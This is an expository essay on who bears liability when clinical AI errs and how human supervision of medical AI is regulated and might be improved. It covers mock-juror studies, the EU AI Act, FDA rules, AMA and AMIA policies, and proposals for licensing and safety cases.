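Berz's conditions are a non-binding proposal for how courts should reason. The requirement for an explanation is the most doubtful. Heatmaps did little to help clinicians notice biased predictions, so a court that required them might favour a tool with a convincing display over a more accurate one. Approval and endorsement are better tests if they depend on good evidence.

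A hospital usually has to pay for an employee's negligence, and it may also be at fault itself if it chose a poor tool or failed to train its staff. Sometimes the hospital also developed the tool. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that hospitals often build their own risk scores for emergency departments, with no outside regulation.

### Claims against the developer

A patient can also sue the developer for selling a defective product. For some kinds of defect, US law does not require proof that the company was careless. But courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks many state-law claims against device makers. In 1996 it had let such claims proceed against a device that reached the market through the 510(k) route, which UpDoc's insulin product also took.

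Another American rule, the learned intermediary doctrine, generally lets the maker of a drug or device satisfy its duty to warn by warning the physician instead of the patient. This gives a developer a legal reason to want a physician involved, even if she doesn't make the product safer. If software treats patients directly, the developer may have to warn them itself.

Lawton and colleagues explain why patients in England usually find it easier to sue the clinician than the developer. To win against the developer, a patient has to identify and prove a defect in software that experts may struggle to understand. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence, and the clinician's employer can afford to pay. English product liability law dates from 1987 and does not seem to cover software sold without hardware. A clinician who loses in court can ask the developer to contribute,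 but the hospital's contract may rule that out.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive removes some of these obstacles for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026:

- Software, including AI, counts as a product.
- The manufacturer can be liable for defects that come from its updates, or from its failure to supply a safety update.
- Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, if the patient shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes full proof too difficult.
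- A clinician's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient if a defect also contributed to the harm.

The last rule carries over from the old directive, but it will matter more now that the law clearly covers software. It partly addresses the complaint about liability sinks, because a developer can't escape a patient's claim by pointing to the physician who approved the output. The new directive doesn't protect the physician, though. Malpractice law remains a national matter, and the patient may still sue her. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to adapt the rules on fault, but later withdrew it.

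Courts have yet to settle what counts as a defect in software that everyone expects to make some mistakes. A tool that finds 95% of brain bleeds misses 5% even when it works as designed. A court might accept each miss as unavoidable, or it might compare the tool with rival products or with radiologists. It would also have to decide whether a clinician's review makes an otherwise unsafe tool safe enough. Research on how well clinicians catch errors could then become evidence.

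There have been few answers so far. Tacconelli and colleagues say there are too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study. Most malpractice cases settle out of court, according to Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), so the disputes that do arise may set no precedent.

### How mock jurors judged radiologists

Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to judge invented cases. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people a case in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer, and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describe the results. The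 table shows the share who sided with the patient or family.

| What participants read | Brain bleed (652 people) | Cancer (682 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its alerts are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

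Participants judged the radiologist's legal liability more harshly when the radiologist had overridden a correct AI alert than when there was no AI. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, their judgments did not differ significantly from those made without AI, unless they were also told how rarely the AI was wrong when it reported no abnormality.

Hindsight may explain part of the penalty. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, it is hard to convince jurors that missing it was excusable. An AI mark on the image could have the same effect. Some hospitals keep these marks permanently with the scans, according to *Radiologist burnout*, so a patient's lawyer could show them to a jury.

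Jurors also see only the alert that turned out to be right. Berz gives an example of a mammogram test that detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. If one woman in 100 has cancer, only about 9% of the women flagged will have it, so a radiologist can dismiss most of the alerts and still be doing her job. In the brain bleed case, participants were much more sympathetic to the radiologist once they knew that half of the alerts were false, but this information helped the radiologist less in the cancer case.

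Bernstein's team then tested whether changing how radiologists work with AI could reduce the penalty. They told 282 people about another case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that AI had correctly flagged. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist had read it once without AI and again with it.

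The second figure is close to the 56.3% for radiologists without AI in the earlier experiment, so reading twice may remove most of the penalty. But participants could have been responding either to the extra effort or to the radiologist forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. A group in which the radiologist read the scan twice, both times with AI, would separate these two explanations.

Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that radiology practices face a trade-off, because reading twice takes longer but should lower liability. The experiment cannot show whether reading twice also protects patients, since the radiologist missed the bleed in both versions. A hospital that adopts the practice could reduce its legal risk and still miss as many bleeds as before.

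### Accepting or rejecting a treatment recommendation

Tacconelli and colleagues studied a treatment decision rather than a missed finding. In their hypothetical case, Ella, a patient with ovarian cancer, suffers harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and her physician had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The researchers repeated an American experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) and added German participants, including physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts.

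| AI's advice and physician's response | 1,202 US adults | 248 German physicians | 1,358 German adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

The paper prints the German physicians' third rating as 60.07, which its other figures show to be a misprint for about 6.07.

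A physician who rejects the AI's recommended dose, whether standard or non-standard, gives the other one, so physicians who gave the same dose can be compared with and without the AI's support. Among US adults, the AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose. Among German physicians, it made no significant difference for the standard dose but raised the rating for the non-standard dose by about 0.76. The German physicians, who could serve as expert witnesses, thought accepting the AI's advice was just as reasonable when it recommended unusual treatment as when it recommended standard treatment.

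These results suggest that malpractice law would not stop doctors from following unusual AI advice, as some legal scholars hadaworried it would, at least when the hospital has adopted the system and uses it routinely. But physicians who rejected standard advice got the lowest rating in all three groups, so a supervisor who thinks a standard recommendation is wrong for her patient has a legal reason not to object.

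The differences are modest, and every average is above the middle of the scale, so participants thought even the least popular decision fairly defensible. They also judged only a single case, in 2023 and 2024, when AI was much less capable. Real jurors hear witnesses and argue with one another before they decide. All of these experiments are better evidence of which way AI shifts a judgment than of how often patients would win.

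### What physicians and patients want

In a 2026 poll by Sermo, an online network for doctors, 99% of physicians agreed that physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted clinical recommendations, and 97% wanted more oversight before AI is widely used in health care. None said that AI should manage routine clinical decisions independently, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*.

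The 99% who agreed with the statement may have meant different things by it, since a physician can have final authority by approving each recommendation or merely by having the power to step in. The term "AI-assisted" also suggests a doctor using a tool, not a renewal service that works alone. Only 76% said that AI should support physicians in clinical decisions and not replace them, so agreement depended on the question. Physicians also have an interest in the answer, since their work and status depend on it.

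Doctors disagree about how much of the blame they should carry. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a bad outcome from AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. A doctor in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a British interview study, accepted being the one who signs the orders but asked how much of the blame for bad advice "falls on the developers".

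The AMA surveyed 1,685 physicians for its *Physician AI sentiment report* (2026). Clear rules on liability ranked highest among the regulatory actions that would build their trust in AI, according to Healthcare Innovation's *AMA Survey* (2026).

Patients also want a clinician involved. In an international survey by the World Endoscopy Organization, 92.3% of patients considered an endoscopist's oversight necessary, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*. Most focus group participants in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* felt strongly that AI should not act autonomously in a clinic. They expected their clinicians to protect them from its mistakes.

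These preferences matter because patients have a say in who treats them, and a safe service does little good if people refuse to use it. However, the preferences are not evidence that supervision is safe. The focus groups expected clinicians to catch the AI's mistakes, but in experiments with planted errors, clinicians often missed them.

A better survey would separate patients' wish for safety from their wish for a physician's involvement. It could ask them to choose between a service in which a physician approves every result and 105 in 1,000 are wrong, and one in which no physician looks and 100 in 1,000 are wrong. Patients who chose the first would show that they value a physician's involvement enough to accept a slightly higher risk. If most switched to the second, the 92.3% would mainly reflect a belief that oversight prevents mistakes.

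## Legal requirements and proposals for better supervision

Most physicians and patients want a clinician involved, but the main AI rules in Europe and the United States do not generally require a professional to approve each output. The EU's AI Act will require developers to build medical AI systems that a person can oversee. US federal law exempts some software from regulation as a medical device if the professional who uses it can check the reasons for its advice.

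An imaginary clinic can illustrate these rules and the proposals for improving on them. It has 1,000 patients with high blood pressure, who send in readings from home. Each month an AI system reviews all their readings and picks out about 200 patients who need a different dose. The clinic could have a physician decide on each change or let the software send the new prescription itself.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

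Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use, and the oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the supervisor must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
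- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires the hospital or clinic to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither article requires anyone to approve each output. Article 14 would allow the clinic's software to change doses by itself if someone could follow what it was doing, reverse a change and shut it down. National rules on who may prescribe could still forbid this.

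Article 14 requires developers to address automation bias only by enabling supervisors to stay aware of it, which a developer might try to do with a warning on the screen or a page in the manual. It does not specify what share of errors supervisors must catch. Awareness alone is unlikely to be enough, since planted errors lowered the scores even of physicians trained in AI. A duty to test supervisors with planted errors would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone.

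### The delay for medical devices

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start on 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028. Until then, developers of medical AI must follow the EU's existing rules for medical devices and diagnostic tests.

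The delay gives standards bodies more time to write the official EU standards for the Act. A developer that follows one of these standards can presume that it meets the part of the Act that the standard covers. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). A developer therefore has no official standard for showing that a physician can oversee its product.

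Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that a medical AI product counts as high-risk if the device rules require an outside body to assess it. The vast majority of such products meet this condition, probably including both versions of the blood pressure software. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves may not count as high-risk.

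Manufacturers had lobbied for an exemption. In its *AI Digital Health Newsletter*, the trade association MedTech Europe argues that the device rules are already rigorous, and that a second set of duties adds paperwork and could delay patients' access to new products. This complaint is fair where both sets of rules require much the same documents. It is weaker for Article 14, because the device rules do not mention automation bias. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) also thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Her paper *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and says they mainly provide more time.

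The requirements could still change before 2028. The European Commission can now limit duties under the AI Act that duplicate the medical device rules. In December 2025 it also proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical AI, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. If that proposal became law, the effect of Article 14 on medicine would depend on how much of the article the new device rules kept.

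### The FDA's test for decision support

Congress exempted some decision support from US device regulation in 2016. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with information about the patient or general medical knowledge, such as guidelines.
- It supports or advises a health professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

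On the last condition, FDA guidance emphasises giving clinicians patient-specific information so that they can "review the basis for each recommendation" and apply their own judgment, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*. The FDA relaxed its guidance somewhat in January 2026. It now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers only one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

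The clinic's software might qualify if it only advises the physician. It could show her that a patient's readings averaged 152 over 94 last month, that his latest kidney test was normal, and which guideline recommends a higher dose. If it gave her only the new dose and a confidence score, she could not check the basis for the recommendation, and the software would probably be a medical device. The version that changes doses itself does not qualify, because it acts instead of advising a professional. It could still reach the market with FDA clearance, as UpDoc's insulin software has.

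This test is weak because it requires only that the professional be able to check the advice, not that she actually do so. Physicians could have caught the false diagnosis of ALS by checking the case, but planted errors like it still lowered scores. Because exempt software skips the FDA's review before sale, the clinician may be the only person outside the company who checks its advice. The exemption works best for software whose advice she can verify in seconds, such as a warning about a recorded allergy.

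### The American Medical Association's policies

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants stricter rules. Its policies are not law, but they guide its lobbying. In June 2026 its delegates voted to seek laws that would make AI tools part of a physician-led team and "used at the direction of the treating physician", according to *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026). The AMA wants AI to assist, not make decisions on its own. It also wants standards for decision support, which might require tools to cite their evidence and explain their advice (Pierce, *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, 2026).

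Its August 2026 framework, written with the Digital Medicine Society, is more flexible about daily work. According to the framework, technology will change individual tasks, but the physician's lasting responsibilities will not change much. Axios lists these responsibilities as human connection, clinical judgment and responsible stewardship of technology.

In October the AMA published a framework for AI agents. *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework includes four questions to guide decisions about liability and licensing. In November the association answered one such question by adopting a policy against licensing AI as a physician. The AMA described this as a "clear line" between a tool that supports health care and the practice of medicine.

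The October and November positions are compatible if software can earn authority over a task while a physician remains responsible for the patient. But in the blood pressure clinic, "at the direction of the treating physician" could mean either of two things. The physician might approve all 200 changes a month, which would take ten hours at three minutes each, or she might set limits for each patient once a year and let the software make changes within them. A clinic with too few physicians might manage only the second.

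The AMA has a good argument that someone must be accountable for the patient's care, but much less evidence that having a physician approve every change makes patients safer. Emanuel and his co-authors would reply that the physician may replace good doses with worse ones.

### Four conditions for effective review

In *npj Digital Medicine*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen also want to keep the clinician, but they start from what she needs to do the job: knowledge of the system, enough time, the authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. According to Duke Health, they apply these conditions from the purchase of a system until its retirement.

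In the clinic, the physician would review each of the 200 changes before the prescription went out. She would need to know, for example, that the software has no record of drugs bought without a prescription. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, so a patient with a high reading might need to stop taking ibuprofen and keep the prescribed dose the same. She would also need the authority to reject a change without a manager's permission, and a way to phone the patient or cancel a prescription before the pharmacy fills it.

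The conditions also suggest when to suspend the software. If the physician fell ill and nobody had time to take over, the clinic should stop sending out changes until someone could, rather than let a colleague approve 200 of them at the end of the day.

The evidence for the four conditions is indirect but fairly strong. Research on aviation and complacency shows that people miss faults when they do not understand the automation or when other tasks compete for their attention. The physicians who supervised g-AMIE asked for more ways to contact patients. But no trial described so far has given one group of supervisors all four conditions and compared the errors they caught with the errors an ordinary group caught.

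Developers can also make the first condition impossible to meet, because a physician can't account for a weakness that the developer hasn't measured or disclosed. According to The Regulatory Review, developers disclosed the racial makeup of their data for fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020.

Ten hours a month may also be too little. Reviewing only the proposed changes would miss patients whose dose the software wrongly left unchanged, and most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study were omissions. Reviewing all 1,000 patients would take 50 hours a month, which a small practice or an understaffed public clinic could hardly spare.

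Critics of human review would add that authority can do harm if the physician uses it badly. The clinic could test for this by slipping ten wrong recommendations into each month's batch and withdrawing any she approved before they reached a patient. Reviewing these would take her about half an hour a month. Independent experts could also judge whether the real recommendations she rejected were sound.

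### Oversight by the whole organisation

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) represents people who work with health data and software. AMIA's *Comprehensive Application of Human Oversight for AI in Clinical Decision Support Tools*, a set of proposed policies, rejects the idea that a clinician who checks the output is a sufficient safeguard. It divides oversight into four "loops":

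| Loop | What people oversee | In the blood pressure clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Design | How the tool works | Patients and clinicians test whether people enter their readings correctly. |
| Clinical | How clinicians use its advice | A physician accepts, changes or rejects each new dose. |
| Governance | Which tools the organisation uses, and on what evidence | A committee decides which drugs the software may handle. |
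| Learning | How the tool performs after launch | An analyst checks each month whether blood pressure and side effects are getting worse. |

Under this scheme, the physician can stop a change for one patient, while the committee can suspend the software for everyone. The committee might do so if the analyst found that patients over 80 were fainting more often after dose increases, a pattern a single physician might never notice.

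AMIA wants more human oversight where a tool could do more harm, and the strictest regulation for systems that act on their own. It also wants people, not just a second AI system, to review a tool's explanations and documentation. That seems wise because AI models can make the same mistakes, although the traffic-light trial suggests that a second system can still help a human reviewer.

Having a clinician in the loop lowers a tool's risk only if the clinician catches enough errors. AMIA's assumption that the degree of human supervision determines a tool's risk is therefore doubtful. AMIA notes that people generally see decision support with a clinician in the loop as lower risk, but a regulator that relaxed its rules whenever a clinician was present would be relying on a safeguard that AMIA itself calls insufficient.

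Officers at Penda Health left fewer red alerts unresolved after managers began coaching them and tracking the alerts. This is some practical evidence for the learning loop, although software fixes may explain part of the improvement.

AMIA doesn't estimate the staff time required, but most of it probably wouldn't depend on the number of patients. If a committee of five met for an hour each month and the analyst needed a full day, the small clinic would need about 13 hours on top of the physician's ten, more than doubling the time it spends on supervision. A hospital network with 20,000 such patients might need little more than the same 13 hours, a small addition to the 200 hours its physicians would spend reviewing changes.

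AMIA also prefers federal law to differing state laws, because conflicting rules confuse developers and clinicians. But a single federal rule could prevent states from running experiments such as Utah's. Its proposals include a public-private partnership to study and test AI in health care, so AMIA does not claim that the right rules are already known. It wants federal tests to measure the documentation and mental effort that AI tools add to clinicians' work.

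### Relying less on the individual clinician

The law professor W. Nicholson Price II doubts that better working conditions will be enough. According to The Regulatory Review, he argues that most clinicians lack the time or expertise to evaluate medical AI. More teaching about AI should help, but he expects automation bias to persist when clinicians are rushed. He therefore wants regulators and medical organisations to do more of the checking.

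For now, Price would keep clinicians in the loop but give each one a clear and limited role, with training and support. In the blood pressure clinic, a nurse might ask each patient about dizziness, missed tablets and other drugs before a change took effect, but she would not have to judge whether the algorithm was biased. The questions would take less than seven hours a month, at two minutes for each of the 200 changes.

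In the long term, he wants the FDA and others to test AI systems that operate with minimal oversight from clinicians, including for use in places with little medical expertise. Developers would have to show that the blood pressure software was safe when no physician corrected its doses. After launch, experts would audit a random sample. If they worked for a regulator or a national body, they could suspend the software in every clinic at once.

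This would suit clinics that cannot afford their own supervision, and Price thinks it could "democratize" medical expertise. It also addresses a flaw in current practice. If a company tests its software with careful physicians and a clinic then uses it with hurried ones, the results may not apply to the clinic's patients.

Clinicians' poor record at catching faulty predictions supports Price's claim that regulators rely too much on clinicians, but it does not show that central testing would work better. Price gives the example of an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where it was developed but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings. A national test would catch such a fault only if it covered many different hospitals. Testing at each hospital would be more reliable, but Price points out that smaller and poorly funded hospitals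 lack the staff for it.

Random audits have a similar limit. Suppose an update makes the software choose unsafe doses for patients with kidney disease, who make up 20 of the clinic's 1,000 patients. A monthly random sample of 50 patients has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and an auditor who saw one bad dose might not recognise a pattern. At ten minutes a case, the 50 audits would take more than eight hours. Checking all 20 kidney patients would take less than three and a half hours and would be much more likely to expose the fault. Auditors should therefore choose some cases by risk, although they will still miss dangers nobody has thought of.

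The AMA would object to any plan that eventually leaves no physician involved. To support his long-term plan, Price would need trials in which unsupervised software did at least as well as ordinary care. Until those exist, his proposal for limited roles is easier to defend.

### A licence for clinical AI

Wachter and Emanuel disagree about supervision, but they and their co-author Bergman propose a licence for autonomous clinical AI, modelled on the one that states give doctors.

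Such a licence might work like a doctor's. A doctor passes exams, trains under supervision and then practises within a specialty, and a medical board can suspend her. The blood pressure software might have to pass a test on past cases and then work for a year with a physician approving each change. If it did well, it could be licensed to treat adults with uncomplicated high blood pressure. The licensing body would audit it afterwards and could suspend the licence after a cluster of serious harms.

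Each of these steps has precedents, but none is sufficient alone. Test scores are only a moderate guide to safety, as the NOHARM results showed. A supervised year in one clinic would produce about 2,400 dose changes. Even if none caused serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as one in 800, by the rule of three. Legion Health's pilot in Utah resembles a supervised training period, but agreement with physicians does not prove that a system is safe.

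Licensing software would also require different rules from licensing doctors. A developer can replace the model behind a product in a day, so a licence would have to specify which updates require a new test. Because a software fault can reach every clinic at once, rather than only one doctor's patients, a board used to hearings that last for months would need the power to suspend a system within hours.

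During the supervised year, the clinic would pay for the same ten hours of review a month as under case-by-case review. After that, its costs could fall almost to zero, and the developer and the licensing body would pay most of the expense. Large companies could afford this more easily than small ones, so licensing might reduce competition. State boards would have to hire software experts, which poorer states might struggle to do.

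The AMA's November policy opposes licensing AI as a physician. A narrow licence for one task would not have to make the software a physician, just as a pharmacist's licence does not make the pharmacist one. But if the AMA objects to software practising medicine at all, it will oppose a narrow licence too. Another objection is that the FDA already reviews medical software. Axios reports that a discussion paper the FDA issued in August considered assessing generative AI devices much as physicians are evaluated, so the agency could take over part of the job. A federal assessment would also spare developers from applying to 50 separate boards.

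### Scope of practice and safety cases

A licence shows that software may do a job in general, but a clinic must also decide what the software may do there and when it must stop. Liu and Liu propose two documents for this, alongside their scale of autonomy. The first is an automation scope of practice, named after the rules on what each kind of health professional may do. It lists the actions the software may take and the conditions for each.

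The table shows what such a document might contain for the blood pressure software. The limits are examples, and a real clinic would have to choose its own.

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| Readings are moderately high, and recent blood tests are normal | The software raises the dose by one step. |
| The last blood test is more than three months old | The software withholds the change and asks the patient to have a test. |
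| The patient feels dizzy, is pregnant or has very high readings | The software sends the case to a physician that day. |
| The developer has updated the model | A physician approves every change until the clinic has reviewed new evidence. |
| The link to the laboratory fails, or two patients go to hospital with low blood pressure in one month | The clinic suspends all automatic changes. |

Of the last three responses, the first removes one patient from the software's control, the second returns the whole clinic to case-by-case review, and the third stops all automatic treatment. A clinic that could only switch the software on or off might hesitate to act on a moderate worry, because switching it off would leave 1,000 patients waiting for a physician.

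Liu and Liu's second document is an autonomy safety case, which links the software's authority to evidence from the place where it works and sets out the remaining risks. The clinic might claim, for instance, that fewer than 1 in 10,000 automatic changes cause serious harm. To support that claim, it would need about 30,000 changes without serious harm, which would take it 12 and a half years to collect on its own. Thirteen similar clinics could collect them in a year by pooling their records, but the evidence would be less specific to each clinic, and one with many frail patients could not safely assume that the pooled rate applied to it.

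Bainbridge's argument that people cannot watch for rare faults supports fixed triggers of this kind, because these triggers do not depend on a physician noticing that something is wrong. But a trigger works only if someone collects the information it needs. If patients do not tell the clinic when they go to hospital, the rule about two admissions will never take effect.

Liu and Liu applied their levels to documented systems and hypothetical scenarios. They acknowledge that these exercises do not show that any system is safe to act by itself, and they call for independent studies of whether their approach is feasible, how much work it creates and how it affects care.

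A small clinic might not use it if the workload is too high. Suppose the first safety case takes 80 hours to write and each of four updates a year takes another 20 hours to assess. That is 160 hours in the first year, more than the 120 hours a physician would have spent approving every change. The hospital network with 20,000 patients would still save a lot of time, since approving its changes would take 2,400 hours a year. Developers could reduce the burden by writing the general part of the case, leaving each clinic to add only its own patients, staff and equipment. The clinic would then depend on the developer for much of the evidence and would need an outside reviewer to check it before giving the software any authority.
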